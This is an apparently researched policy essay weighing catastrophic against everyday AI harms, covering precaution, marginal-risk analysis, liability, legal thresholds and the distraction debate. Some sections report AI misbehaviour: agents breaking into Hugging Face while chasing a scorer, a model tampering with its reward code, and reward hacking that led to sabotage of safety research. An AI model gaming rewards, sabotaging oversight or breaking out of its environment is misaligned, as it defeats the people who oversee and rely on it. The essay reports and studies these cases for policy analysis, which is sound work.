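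The argument from irreversibility covers only part of what people mean by catastrophic risk. A cyberattack or an epidemic that killed a million people would be appalling, but the survivors could investigate it, change the rules and rebuild. Anyone who makes this argument has to show that the harm would be permanent.

Under the version of the precautionary principle that Kasirzadeh describes, the lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to forgo protection against a potential catastrophe. The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein has criticised stronger versions because precautions carry risks of their own, so a rule against taking any risk would forbid both acting and not acting. But he defends a narrower version for catastrophes whose probability nobody can estimate. In those cases it can make sense to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad.

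In the example, that rule favours capability tests, because the worst result of skipping them is a million deaths. It would favour them even if they removed only 0.05% of the risk instead of 5%, which is hard to accept when the product tests would save 30 lives a year. The rule is more convincing when a precaution costs little and works.

Precautions against AI can also backfire in the way Sunstein warns about. The Hugging Face break-in began in a capability test, and safeguards on commercial models then hindered the investigation. Neither case proves that the precautions were mistaken, but an account of the worst case is incomplete if it counts only the dangers of leaving a model untested.

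### Harm compared with what?

Some of the harm that criminals now do with AI would have happened anyway. Marginal risk is the part that AI adds. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, set out six steps for assessing it in models that anyone can download:

1. Name the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have.
2. Describe the risk that exists without these models.
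3. Describe the defences that exist without them.
4. Look for evidence that the models add to the risk.
5. Ask how easily defenders could respond.
6. State the uncertainties and assumptions.

A review of seven earlier studies of misuse found that six had incomplete analyses. One common gap concerned biology. A model may give accurate information about dangerous pathogens, but this adds little if the same information is already on the internet.

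Their own results reversed the usual order of concern. In early 2024 they judged the marginal risk low for automated searches for software flaws, since attackers already had tools for this and defenders could use the models too. They judged it considerable for fake sexual images of real people, because downloadable models could be adapted to depict a particular person, ran on an ordinary laptop or phone, and required no editing skills.

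The judgement about images has held up well, as became clear when Grok made a similar ability available to everyone on X. The judgement about software flaws is now out of date. Kapoor and colleagues based it on the explicit assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders, and the results for Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Astra put that assumption in doubt. Neither model can be downloaded, but OpenAI expects downloadable models to catch up soon.

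Kapoor and colleagues also acknowledge that their method doesn't weigh a model's benefits against its risks and can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. A method that requires evidence of added harm will tend to give more weight to harms that have already happened.

Everyday systems need the same comparison. *MARIA* (Chen, Ma and colleagues, 2025) proposes comparing a new AI system with the process it would replace, even when nobody knows the right answers. That is often the case in hiring, because employers never learn how well rejected applicants would have done the job.

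The result depends on the baseline. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates comparisons with a world that lacks modern AI from comparisons with the riskiest models already available. Suppose ten models come out one after another, and each raises the yearly probability of the million-death catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. Each model adds only 10 expected deaths a year compared with its predecessor, but once the last one is released, expected deaths are 100 a year higher than in a world without any of them.

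This matters in practice because companies have reserved the right to use rivals as their baseline. In October 2025, Williams and colleagues found that at least 6 of the 13 organisations with published safety frameworks referred to risk relative to competitors' models. OpenAI's framework, for example, allowed it to relax its safeguards if another developer released a similarly dangerous model without comparable safeguards, provided the overall risk of severe harm did not rise meaningfully and OpenAI stayed more protective than the rival.

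This argument has some merit for catastrophic misuse. If an attacker can already get what they need from one model, making a second model withhold it protects few people. But it is a poor argument for weakening protection against everyday harms. A company that relaxed its suicide safeguards because a rival had done so would expose its own users to a new danger, and the harm would grow with the number of users. Williams and colleagues observe that an aviation company could hardly persuade a regulator to accept lower standards because a competitor had killed more passengers.

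### Do small harms add up?

Calculating expected harm also requires adding together harms to different people, and some philosophers dispute that this can be done. T. M. Scanlon imagines a technician in agony, trapped under equipment at a television station during a World Cup match. Rescuing him would interrupt the broadcast. Scanlon thinks we should rescue him no matter how many viewers would be annoyed, because no single viewer would lose anything comparable. By the same reasoning, making a billion chatbot users slightly lonelier could not outweigh even one death.

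That would matter for mild flattery or dependence, where each injury is small. It doesn't apply to the 100 chatbot deaths in the example, since each of those people loses as much as anyone would in a catastrophe. A small harm is also different from a small chance of a large one. If a product gives each of a billion users a one-in-a-million chance of dying, the risk to each user is trivial, but the product will still kill about 1,000 people.

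A total can hide who suffers and when. The biased health-risk score mainly harmed Black patients, which is unjust in a way that a count of missed treatments doesn't capture. A million deaths in one month would probably also cause more further deaths than a million spread over decades, because hospitals and food supplies would fail. Analysts can include those further deaths when they estimate severity, but can easily forget to.

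### Preparing instead of predicting

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists associated with Princeton, think policy should depend much less on forecasts like these. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they argue that nobody has a sound basis for estimating the probability of an AI catastrophe, and that governments should favour resilience, the ability to withstand and recover from whatever goes wrong. They expect AI's effects to unfold over decades because organisations are slow to adopt new technology, and they think this leaves time to adapt. They also worry that restricting advanced AI to a few companies would make society more fragile.

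A hospital shows the appeal of their view. If it keeps offline backups and trains its staff to work without computers, its patients are safer whether the attacker is an AI agent or an ordinary criminal, and nobody has to know which is more likely. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in *International AI Safety Report 2026*, also see a role for resilience, because other measures will probably fail to prevent some incidents. They mention strengthening critical infrastructure and building institutions that can respond to new threats.

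The main reply is that AI may improve faster than people can prepare. On the AI Security Institute's expert-level hacking puzzles, the best models went from complete failure to mostly succeeding in about a year, while hospitals often take years to replace old systems. Slow adoption is reassuring if the danger comes from organisations using AI, but attackers don't have to wait for the rest of society, and slow adoption makes matters worse if defenders are the ones who lag. Resilience also doesn't help against a loss from which nobody could recover.

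The reply is strongest for cyberattacks, which need little besides software, and weaker for weapons that require a laboratory. It is also more an argument for starting early on resilience than an argument against it. Defenders can use capability tests to learn what to prepare for. A test that can't stop a model's release may still save lives if hospitals and software makers learn of the danger a few months before attackers can exploit it.

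### When everyday harms lead to a catastrophe

Kasirzadeh argues that everyday harms, which the example counted separately from catastrophe, can help cause one. On what she calls the decisive view, an AI catastrophe would be a single abrupt event, typically caused by a system far more intelligent than people that pursues a goal they didn't intend. On her accumulative view, smaller harms build up and interact until society is so fragile that one more shock causes a collapse from which it can't recover.

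She illustrates this with a scenario set in 2040. AI-made fakes have ruined public debate, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and surveillance has destroyed people's trust in government. Then an AI-driven cyberattack cuts off power across three continents. Markets crash, false stories turn people against one another, and governments are too busy with problems at home to cooperate. Regional conflicts grow into larger wars. Society does not survive the blackout, though it might have if the earlier harms had not weakened it.

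Kasirzadeh answers two objections. The first is that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity. She replies that the modern world is far more tightly connected, as the COVID-19 pandemic showed by disrupting economies everywhere. The second is that nobody could track so many interacting harms. She replies that the complexity is realistic and calls for systems that monitor for early signs of instability.

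Her second reply is less convincing as a guide to testing. If almost any harm might contribute to a collapse, testers need to know which ones contribute most. Fake videos that destroy trust in elections plausibly make a society more fragile, while a missed case of sepsis, however terrible for the patient, probably doesn't. Kasirzadeh accepts that not all social harms threaten civilisation, and wants researchers to use simulations to study how these harms interact. Capability testers would also have plenty to do in her scenario, because a cyberattack on power grids triggers it.

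If she is right, the chatbot's death total is incomplete. Suppose that, besides causing 100 deaths, it weakened society enough to raise the yearly probability of the million-death catastrophe by 1 in 100,000. That would add 10 expected deaths. An effect ten times as large would add 100, doubling the total. These figures are invented, and nobody knows whether the real effect is close to either one.

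*What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) applies a similar idea to conversations. It argues that individually acceptable replies can lead to serious harm through repetition, order, persistence and feedback, though it offers its scenario as an illustration, not as evidence. If this happens, a test that scores one reply at a time could pass every reply in a conversation that leads to serious harm.

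### Acting before the evidence is in

Governments have to choose what to test before anyone settles these disputes. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. AI changes quickly, while evidence about its effects comes in slowly. If governments act early, they may lock in measures that don't work or even do harm, but waiting may leave people unprotected.

The evidence is also stronger for some harms than for others. Bengio and colleagues consider it robust for harms from AI-generated media and for cybersecurity, but for dangers that depend on future abilities, it consists of modelling, laboratory studies and theory. They focused on frontier risks partly because the dilemma is worst where scientific understanding is weakest, and they dropped subjects that the previous edition had covered, such as bias and privacy.

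The dilemma also arises outside frontier models. Companion apps have tens of millions of users and change too quickly for long-term studies to keep up, so parents and regulators can't wait for conclusive evidence about them.

In 2025, several developers' tests could not rule out that new models would meaningfully help novices make biological weapons, so the developers added more safeguards before release without waiting for proof of the risk. That was reasonable, because a company can loosen an unnecessary filter later but can't recall a model that the public has already downloaded. Reversibility is therefore a better guide to when to act than whether the harm is catastrophic or everyday.

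Properly contained testing is usually one of the safer early actions because it produces some of the missing evidence without committing anyone to a permanent rule.

### Rules in advance or lawsuits afterwards

A government can make companies test a product before anyone is hurt, or it can let victims sue afterwards and rely on the threat of damages to make companies careful. The legal economist Steven Shavell studied this choice long before modern AI. His *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) identifies four considerations:

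- whether the regulator or the company knows more about the risk
- whether the company could pay for all the harm it caused
- whether it might escape being sued
- how much each system costs to run

Lawsuits work best when the company understands the danger better than the regulator does, can pay the full damages, and expects its victims to sue. The table applies the four considerations to one harm of each kind.

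| | A model helps an attacker release a pathogen | A chatbot worsens a teenager's suicidal crisis |
|---|---|---|
| **Knowledge** | The developer knows the model; governments know more about weapons and attackers | The company knows most, because it holds the conversations |
| **Ability to pay** | No developer could pay | A large company could; a small one might not |
| **Chance of escaping a lawsuit** | High if investigators can't trace the attack to a model | Substantial, since many families never sue and causation is hard to prove |
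| **Running costs** | Few developers to supervise, but the work never stops | A great many products to supervise; courts act only after a complaint |

The case for setting rules in advance is strong for the pathogen, even though regulators know less about the models than developers do, mainly because a developer could not pay for all the harm. American regulators value preventing one death at more than $10 million, which puts a million deaths above $10 trillion. A company worth $500 billion can lose at most a twentieth of that, so the threat of damages gives it far too little reason to be careful. It also gains nothing by planning for lawsuits that would come after it had collapsed.

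In the suicide case, the company is best placed to spot the danger, and a large one can afford to compensate a family, so lawsuits should have some effect. They have less effect on small companies. Character.AI went bankrupt with its settlements reportedly unpaid, and another claim does little to deter a company that is already running out of money. Lawsuits also do little about harms whose victims never find out, such as when software wrongly rejects a job application.

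In *A Model of the Optimal Use of Liability and Safety Regulation* (1984), Shavell shows that using both liability and regulation is generally better than using either alone. Regulation falls short because regulators lack information, and liability falls short because some injurers escape suit or can't pay. For chatbots, a regulator could require a basic test of how a product handles a crisis, and courts could deal with the failures the test missed. Even after passing the test, the company would still have a reason to fix a danger only it had noticed.

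## Which models do legal thresholds cover, and which harms do they leave out?

A government that requires testing before anyone is hurt must decide who has to test. It does this with a threshold, a feature that brings a model or a company under a rule. Lawmakers mainly use five: the computing power used to train the model, the size of the company, what the model can do, how many people use it, and what they use it for. Few systems meet all five, so the choice of threshold largely determines which harms a law can address.

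### Five ways to draw the line

Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, according to the European Commission's text of *Article 51*. US state laws such as California's SB 53 set the threshold at 10²⁶, ten times higher.

Developers can estimate compute before training starts, and *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) calls it the most concrete of the EU's criteria. But it is only a proxy for danger. Better data and methods can improve a model without extra compute, so *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests using compute as a first filter to pick out models for closer examination.

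A company whose model exceeds the EU's training-compute threshold can argue that the model's actual capabilities pose no systemic risk, as Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025) explains. The European Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk. *The Case for ESM3 as a General-Purpose AI Model with Systemic Risk* (2026) argues that the Commission could do this with ESM3, a biology model trained with only 10²⁴ operations. The AI Act's criteria for designation mention biological sequences.

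California also uses company size as a threshold. SB 53 places some duties on every developer of a frontier model and more on those with annual revenue above $500 million, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Enacts AI Frontier Model Disclosure Law* (2025). Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law* estimates that five to eight companies are in the upper tier, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta. A company that develops no frontier model is in neither tier, whatever its revenue.

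A threshold based on measured capability comes closest to what people fear. In the EU, Article 51 also covers models whose test results show high-impact capabilities. But Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025) point out in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* that if a law applies only once a company finds a dangerous ability, the company has a reason not to look for one. Experts also disagree about which results should count as dangerous, and a new ability may appear during training, when it is hardest to measure.

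The EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, bases its threshold on user numbers instead. Its strictest rules apply to services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT under these rules, the first AI chatbot to be included. OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly EU users of ChatGPT's search function, according to Search Engine Journal's *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU*. Business Standard's *EU classifies ChatGPT as 'Very Large Online Search Engine' under DSA* lists effects on minors and on users' mental well-being among the risks that OpenAI must now assess.

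The designation is based on ChatGPT's search function, though, and a teenager in crisis is more likely to be chatting than searching. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT's DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, think the Commission could treat the chat function as a "related system" whose risks OpenAI must also assess, but they consider the question open. Much of the designation's value against everyday harm depends on whether chat is included.

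Rules based on type of use apply regardless of the model's size or popularity. Most of the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, have been delayed and will apply from 2 December 2027. A ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material, or sexual images of people without their consent, will apply from 2 December 2026 (The Brussels Times' *EU's landmark AI Act imposes sweeping controls on tech giants* gives both dates). Britain has relied more heavily on this approach. *From Turing to Tomorrow* (Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman, 2025) describes how successive governments left existing regulators to govern AI at the point of use and did not regulate the development of frontier models.

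### The EU's definition of systemic risk

The AI Act reserves its heaviest duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk". Article 3 defines this as a risk "specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose AI models" that significantly affects the EU market "due to their reach" or because of foreseeable harm to health, safety, fundamental rights or society. The risk must also be able to spread at scale through products that other companies build on the model.

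Under the definition, the risk has to come from high-impact capabilities, and reach is one way such a risk can become significant. A very popular model with ordinary abilities therefore may not qualify.

Other parts of the Act give reach more weight. The European Commission's text of *Recital 111*, one of the explanatory passages that precede the articles, states that a model should count as posing systemic risk if it has high-impact capabilities or a significant impact on the market because of its reach. The EU AI Act's *Recital 110* adds that systemic risks grow with capabilities and reach, and gives discriminatory content as an example. Annex XIII, which lists the criteria for designation, presumes that a model has high reach once at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU have access to it. It also lists the number of registered end users, but sets no threshold. Passing the 10,000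 mark doesn't classify a model automatically, because the Commission must still decide that the model's capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models.

Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, examine which risks the words "specific to" exclude. A narrow reading covers only kinds of risk that no older model poses. Almost nothing qualifies under this reading, because older models can also help with cyberattacks and disinformation. A broad reading covers risks from anything advanced models can do, including writing ordinary text, so discrimination and false information qualify too. Hacker and colleagues prefer the broad reading but conclude that the law supports an intermediate one, in which a risk counts if it is significantly greater in the most advanced models.

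On that reading, a harm that old and new models cause equally often isn't systemic, however many people it hurts. A model could also lose its classification when others overtake it, even if it is as widely used and as dangerous as before.

The EU's code of practice, which companies can follow to show that they comply, has a similar emphasis. It specifies four systemic risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Companies must consider fundamental rights when they look for further risks, but discrimination isn't one of the four.

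Hacker and colleagues think the Digital Services Act identifies systemic risk better, because it doesn't require a platform to be among the most advanced. They accept that a legislature may have good practical reasons to put duties on only a few models, such as sparing small companies or concentrating on the most likely sources of harm. But they object to a definition that implies other models can't cause systemic harm. Their strong counterexample is image models far from the frontier, which people have used to "nudify" photographs on a large scale.

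### Covering companies instead of models

Dean Ball, a policy analyst who later joined the White House science office, and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argue that laws on frontier AI should cover large developers rather than particular models or uses. Their main example against compute thresholds is o1-mini, which OpenAI released in September 2024, the same month California's governor vetoed SB 1047. According to a California State Assembly analysis, that bill would have covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. Many people expected the next frontier model to be much larger than the last, but OpenAI released o1, which it had trained to reason at length before answering, and o1-mini, a far smaller version that beat many frontier models at coding and mathematics.

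A rough calculation shows how far o1-mini probably was from the threshold. Training compute is approximately 6 × parameters × tokens. Research released by Microsoft, OpenAI's partner, put o1-mini at about 100 billion parameters, although that figure may be wrong. Suppose that OpenAI trained it on 15 trillion tokens, about as many as Meta used for Llama 3:

6 × 10¹¹ × 1.5 × 10¹³ = 9 × 10²⁴ operations

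That is close to the EU's threshold but less than a tenth of California's. The formula leaves out the later training that taught the model to reason, which observers at the time estimated at 10 to 20% of a model's total compute. Including it would put o1-mini at most slightly above the EU's threshold and still far below California's 10²⁶.

A model like o1 also does better when it has more computing power for each answer, which a training threshold doesn't count. Such a threshold would also miss a hundred small models working together. Even counting the training operations is hard, because lawmakers have to decide whether to include failed training runs, or the compute that one model uses to write training data for another. The EU does include the latter. A company just below the threshold will prefer a way of counting that keeps it there.

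Ball and Ramakrishnan are just as critical of rules based on use. If a model has learned in training to deceive people, its users can hardly be expected to detect the deception. Such rules can also cover far too much. They argue that Texas's proposed HB 1709 might have required an employer to write an impact assessment before advertising a job on social media, because an algorithm would influence who saw the advertisement.

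Their alternative would apply to any company that spends more than $1 billion a year developing advanced general-purpose AI. They compare AI developers with banks rather than drug makers, because a pill doesn't normally become more dangerous after it leaves the factory, while a failure inside a bank can quickly make a safe product risky. A law that covers the company can also deal with dangers that no test of a model would reveal, such as an employee who sabotages its safety systems or a rival state that steals its methods.

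A company could try to stay below a spending threshold by dividing its spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan reply that courts and regulators already know how to treat related companies as one, and that the tactic would be obvious with so few firms at the frontier. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) addresses it by defining an "affiliate" as a person or company under common control with another.

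The objection that dangerous abilities may spread to developers who spend far less is harder to answer. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the largest companies would still need special rules, since the newest dangers would appear there first. For systems from developers who spend less, they recommend making critical infrastructure more resilient, but concede that on how to regulate them "we do not have any very good answer". Their proposal covers only frontier risks. It leaves out narrow software, such as systems that process insurance claims, and they note that identity fraud and the distribution of child sexual abuse material are already illegal. Its spending threshold is also a poor guide to danger in a field like biology, where a specialised model can be cheap.

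Rules that cover whole companies can also address everyday harm. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler et al., 2026), whose contributors include Ball and Ramakrishnan, calls for independent auditors to examine companies for four categories of risk. One category includes addiction to AI and the facilitation of self-harm. Auditors could therefore examine both whether OpenAI's agents can hack and whether its chatbots contribute to teenage suicide, but the scheme would not cover a small companion app.

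### What the thresholds miss

The table shows which thresholds would normally cover each of four kinds of system. Its company-size threshold follows California's definition, which includes only companies that also develop frontier models.

| | Compute | Company size | Capability | Users | Type of use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Companion app on a small downloadable model** | No | No | No | Only if it is hugely popular | Only if a rule names companion apps |
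| **"Nudify" tool on an open image model** | No | No | No | Rarely | Yes, under the EU ban |
| **Sepsis-prediction tool in hospitals** | No | No | No | No | Yes, if the rule covers medical software |
| **Frontier model used only inside a laboratory** | Usually | Usually | Yes, if somebody tests it | No | Rarely |

Capability thresholds leave out the first three because none of them needs advanced abilities to do harm. A user threshold may miss them too. Character.AI, one of the best-known companion apps, had well under 45 million users worldwide, so it would not have come under the strictest platform rules even if all of them had lived in the EU. Counting users is a sensible way to find the products that could do the most total harm, but it misses smaller apps that are much more dangerous to each user, as companion apps may well be.

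Product thresholds have the opposite gap, because they miss models that have no customers yet. An unreleased model can still do damage, as OpenAI's research model did when it took part in the attack on Hugging Face. EU law is unclear about such models. The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models that a company uses for research, development or prototyping before putting them on the market. A separate exemption covers some models that companies use only for internal processes, but the European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) explains that it doesn't apply to models with systemic risk. A company that runs its business on a model with systemic risk therefore can't avoid the rules by keeping it in-house, but a company that is still developing such a model perhaps can. Business use and development overlap in practice, because AI companies use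 unfinished models to write their own code.

SB 53 deals with this more directly. According to PolicyRisk's *California SB 53*, large developers must send the state a summary of the catastrophic risks from internal use, normally every three months. The attack on Hugging Face was over within a week, so a quarterly summary could not have stopped it.

### How soon do frontier abilities become ordinary?

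A legal threshold that covers only today's frontier models will miss later models that are just as capable but no longer at the frontier. In 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best models anyone can download were about four months behind the frontier. Britain's AI Security Institute put the gap at four to seven months for cyber tasks. Brundage and colleagues count a system as frontier if it is no more than a year behind the best, so the leading downloadable models qualify under their definition.

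This is a good argument for testing the newest models even if nobody plans to release them widely. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April 2026. If the institute's estimate held, a downloadable model with similar hacking skills would have arrived between August and November. Software makers can fix many known flaws in that time, but a hospital can't replace its old computer systems.

The warning may be longer in practice, because a model can match another on tests and still be worse at real attacks, and because the largest downloadable models need expensive hardware. The attacker who targeted Perplexity in the autumn wanted credentials for closed frontier models, which suggests that the downloadable ones weren't yet good enough for everything. But there may be no warning when a company puts its newest model straight into a popular chatbot.

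Early tests are less useful for predicting everyday harms, which depend on how a company designs its product and who uses it. For example, Kapoor and colleagues warned about fake nudes nearly two years before Grok began producing them by editing strangers' photographs on X. Because the ability was already known, another test of a frontier model would have added little. Testing Grok itself, by uploading a photograph of a clothed person and asking for a bikini, could have caught the problem in minutes.

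Frontier tests therefore give useful warning of what criminals will soon be able to do with ordinary tools. They can't show whether next year's companion app will respond well to a suicidal teenager, because today's models can already reply well or badly.

### Do the two kinds of harm share causes?

Tests for one kind of harm could still inform tests for the other if the same training flaw causes both. The best candidate is training on users' approval, which can reward flattery. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o within days because it made ChatGPT too flattering. OpenAI later said that it had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training signals, and that this had probably weakened the signal that kept flattery in check. Some of its expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but the company released the update because its measurements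 and trials with users looked good.

The agents that attacked Hugging Face had a similar fault, since they were trying to satisfy a scorer rather than do the task. In *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, Denison, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) tested whether one fault can lead to the other. They trained a model on tasks it could cheat at, first by flattering users about their political views and later by falsifying a checklist. They then gave it access to the code that calculated its reward, which it had never had in training. It rewrote the code to raise its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, while a model without this training never did so in 100,000. Training the model not to cheat on the early tasks reduced this tampering but didn't eliminate it.

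So flattery and more serious cheating can share an origin, and flattery in a chatbot is a reason to look more closely at agents built on the same model. But the link is weak, since the model tampered with its reward in only about 0.14% of trials, even after training designed to encourage tampering. A model that passes a test for flattery could also still cheat in other ways.

Later work suggests that cheating itself is more dangerous than it had seemed. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues taught a model about ways to cheat, then trained it on programming tasks where those tricks worked. The model learned to cheat and also began to sabotage safety research, which it hadn't been trained to do. This supports testing programming agents for cheating more than it supports using a chatbot's flattery to predict sabotage,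 because the experiment didn't begin with flattery.

Even if harms share a cause, *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) gives regulators a reason to be careful about relying on a single safety score. The paper compared models' results on safety benchmarks with their general ability. Many of the benchmarks tracked general ability closely, so a developer could appear to have made its model safer when it had only made it more capable. But more capable models posed more danger when tested for knowledge that could help someone build a weapon.

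A model's capability can also be a poor predictor of how safe the finished product is. In the McGill audit, ChatGPT gave in to a persistent attacker far more often than Claude did. OpenAI and Anthropic both build frontier models, so the gap more likely comes from how they train their models and what safeguards they add than from capability.

Both kinds of harm may also result partly from how a company responds to its own alarms. OpenAI's software allegedly flagged Adam Raine's messages, and an alert about its agents reached staff before the attack on Hugging Face, but neither warning prevented the harm. The cases involved different teams and systems, so the resemblance may be a coincidence. But an auditor could investigate both by raising a test alarm and checking who reads it, how quickly, and whether that person has the authority to stop anything.

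## Does attention to catastrophic risk draw effort away from everyday harms?

Many critics of the AI industry think warnings about catastrophe make it harder to deal with the harm AI already does. A *Nature* editorial in June 2023 urged people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday". *Big bang, low bar*, a paper on how the public should judge extreme risks, uses that editorial as its main example of this view.

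The argument intensified again in September 2026, when the researcher Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, another Anthropic researcher, put the chance at more than 10% within ten years.

The critics could mean that warnings about catastrophic risk change what the public worries about, which laws legislatures pass, or what testing bodies and funders do. Their claim may be true of one of these and false of the others. People can worry about extinction without worrying any less about fraud, but an agency that spends its whole budget on hacking experts can't also hire psychiatrists.

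### The critics' case

The science writer Philip Ball accepts that Coxon and Hubinger are sincere. But in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems* (2026), he complains that interviewers defer to people who build the technology, and that nobody asks how Hubinger arrived at his number. He argues that fraud, AI-made child sexual abuse material and political deepfakes need urgent legislation. In a longer essay for Prospect, Ball quotes Jack Stilgoe, who studies science policy at University College London. Stilgoe thinks governments that write rules for a "future fantasy" will neglect the technology they already have.

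Ball also thinks that talk of rogue AI shifts blame away from companies. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, many reports described the model as having "gone rogue". Ball prefers the account of the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell, who points out that OpenAI had switched off the safeguards and lacked proper security.

The computer scientist Cal Newport similarly argues in *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026) that nobody knows how to build superintelligence, but companies that believe they are racing toward it become careless. He compares OpenAI's experiment to putting a fleet of experimental self-driving cars on a motorway, hoping that one will win a navigation contest. He expects cyberattacks rather than extinction and wants governments to intervene.

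Carelessness doesn't fully explain the escape, since OpenAI's agents also exploited unknown flaws. But if Ball and Newport are right that OpenAI was careless, someone should supervise how frontier companies run their experiments. Many people who fear a catastrophe want that supervision too.

Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, disagrees with them more deeply. In El Español's *Emily Bender, experta en IA* (2026), she argues that people who predict doom and people who predict utopia tell the same story, in which companies have built all-powerful machines or are about to. She thinks this story helps sell the product. Focal News' *UW's Emily Bender* (2026) reports her warning that the large sums going into AI could be used to steer regulators toward speculative dangers. She wants regulators to look at harm to workers, schools, health care and the environment.

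The Nation's *The Real AI Threat Is Already Here* adds that fear of machines disobeying people distracts from the harm they do when following orders. Its main example is Lavender, a system the Israeli army used to draw up lists of people to kill in Gaza, according to the Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham.

Neither capability tests nor product tests would do much about several of these harms. Testing a chatbot won't reveal whether a data centre is raising local water bills or whether an employer is about to replace its staff. On these issues, the critics are mostly competing for the attention of journalists and legislators rather than for testers' time.

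### Do AI companies gain from the warnings?

Some critics think alarm about AI helps companies attract money. Thomas Dekeyser, who has written a history of resistance to technology, told NPR in *Could AI kill us all?* (2026) that the idea of an ultrapowerful technology helps companies looking for immense investment. Others suspect regulatory capture, in which companies use fear to obtain rules that suit them and keep out competitors. This accusation doesn't come only from the left. The Nation quotes David Sacks, a venture capitalist who has advised President Trump on AI, making it against Anthropic.

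Big Technology's *It's Time to Bring Some Sanity to the AI Risk Conversation* replies that the warnings are terrible marketing because they encourage politicians to call for pauses just when the companies need to grow fast enough to justify their valuations and sell shares to the public. In one example of the harm a dangerous reputation can do, the US government blocked Anthropic's most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June 2026 on national-security grounds, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. However, Anthropic's shares began trading in November, about ten weeks after Coxon's resignation. The warnings evidently didn't stop the sale, though that doesn't show that they helped.

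The capture theory does not fit some laws well. California's heaviest duties, for example, fall only on a few large companies, so they do little to keep small rivals out. A company could still gain by drawing scrutiny toward the risks it is least likely to have to pay for.

OpenAI's lobbying fits either interpretation. In June 2026 the company called for the US government's AI testing centre to get more resources and responsibilities, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted in Hindustan Times. A company that feared scrutiny of its models would be unlikely to ask for that. But the centre concentrates on dangers such as hacking and weapons, while the lawsuits against OpenAI are mostly about how ChatGPT talks to people in distress. We also can't tell from a company's motive for raising an alarm whether the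 alarm diverts anyone's attention.

### What the public worries about

The best evidence on public opinion comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025). Hoes and Gilardi ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 people, 1,500 in Britain and the rest in the United States. Some participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI as a threat to humanity. Others read about present harms such as bias and misinformation, or about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. Everyone then rated the dangers and benefits of AI.

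The table shows how the headlines about existential risk changed people's ratings, compared with the control group.

| Rating | Study 1 (3,000 people) | Study 2 (3,000 people) | Study 3 (4,800 people) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1 to 5) | +0.28 | not measured this way | +0.25 |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1 to 5) | +0.18 | not measured this way | +0.12, could be chance |
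| Likelihood of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | +0.36, could be chance | +0.07, could be chance |
| Impact of immediate harm (1 to 10) | not measured | −0.42, borderline | +0.11, could be chance |

Only the borderline result in Study 2 supports the critics. People who had read about extinction thought immediate harms would matter somewhat less if they happened. But Hoes and Gilardi had registered 69 hypotheses across the three studies, and with that many, some results will look significant by chance. After they corrected for this, the effect narrowly missed the usual standard of significance.

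Study 3 was larger and didn't reproduce the fall. The published figures imply a plausible range from a drop of about 0.2 points to a rise of about 0.4. There might be a small distraction effect, but probably not one as large as Study 2 suggested. In Study 3, people rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones whichever headlines they had read.

A survey experiment like this can't show what months of alarming news would do, because participants read a handful of headlines once. More importantly, participants could rate every danger highly without giving anything up, while newspapers have limited front-page space and legislatures have limited days in session. The experiments show that worry about one danger needn't reduce worry about another, but they don't show that institutions never have to choose.

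*Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes* nevertheless cites the study as proof that the distraction claim "simply is not true". Hoes was more careful in the University of Zurich's announcement of the results, saying that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present problems.

Polls also suggest that many people hold both worries at once. The Nation cites a finding by the data scientist David Shor that 64% of American voters think it at least somewhat likely that AI could threaten humanity's survival. An earlier poll found that 90% of Americans wanted Congress to put protecting children from AI ahead of growth in the technology sector. If both figures applied to the same group of people, at least 54% of them would have to hold both views. (The polls used different samples and questions, so this is only a rough guide.)

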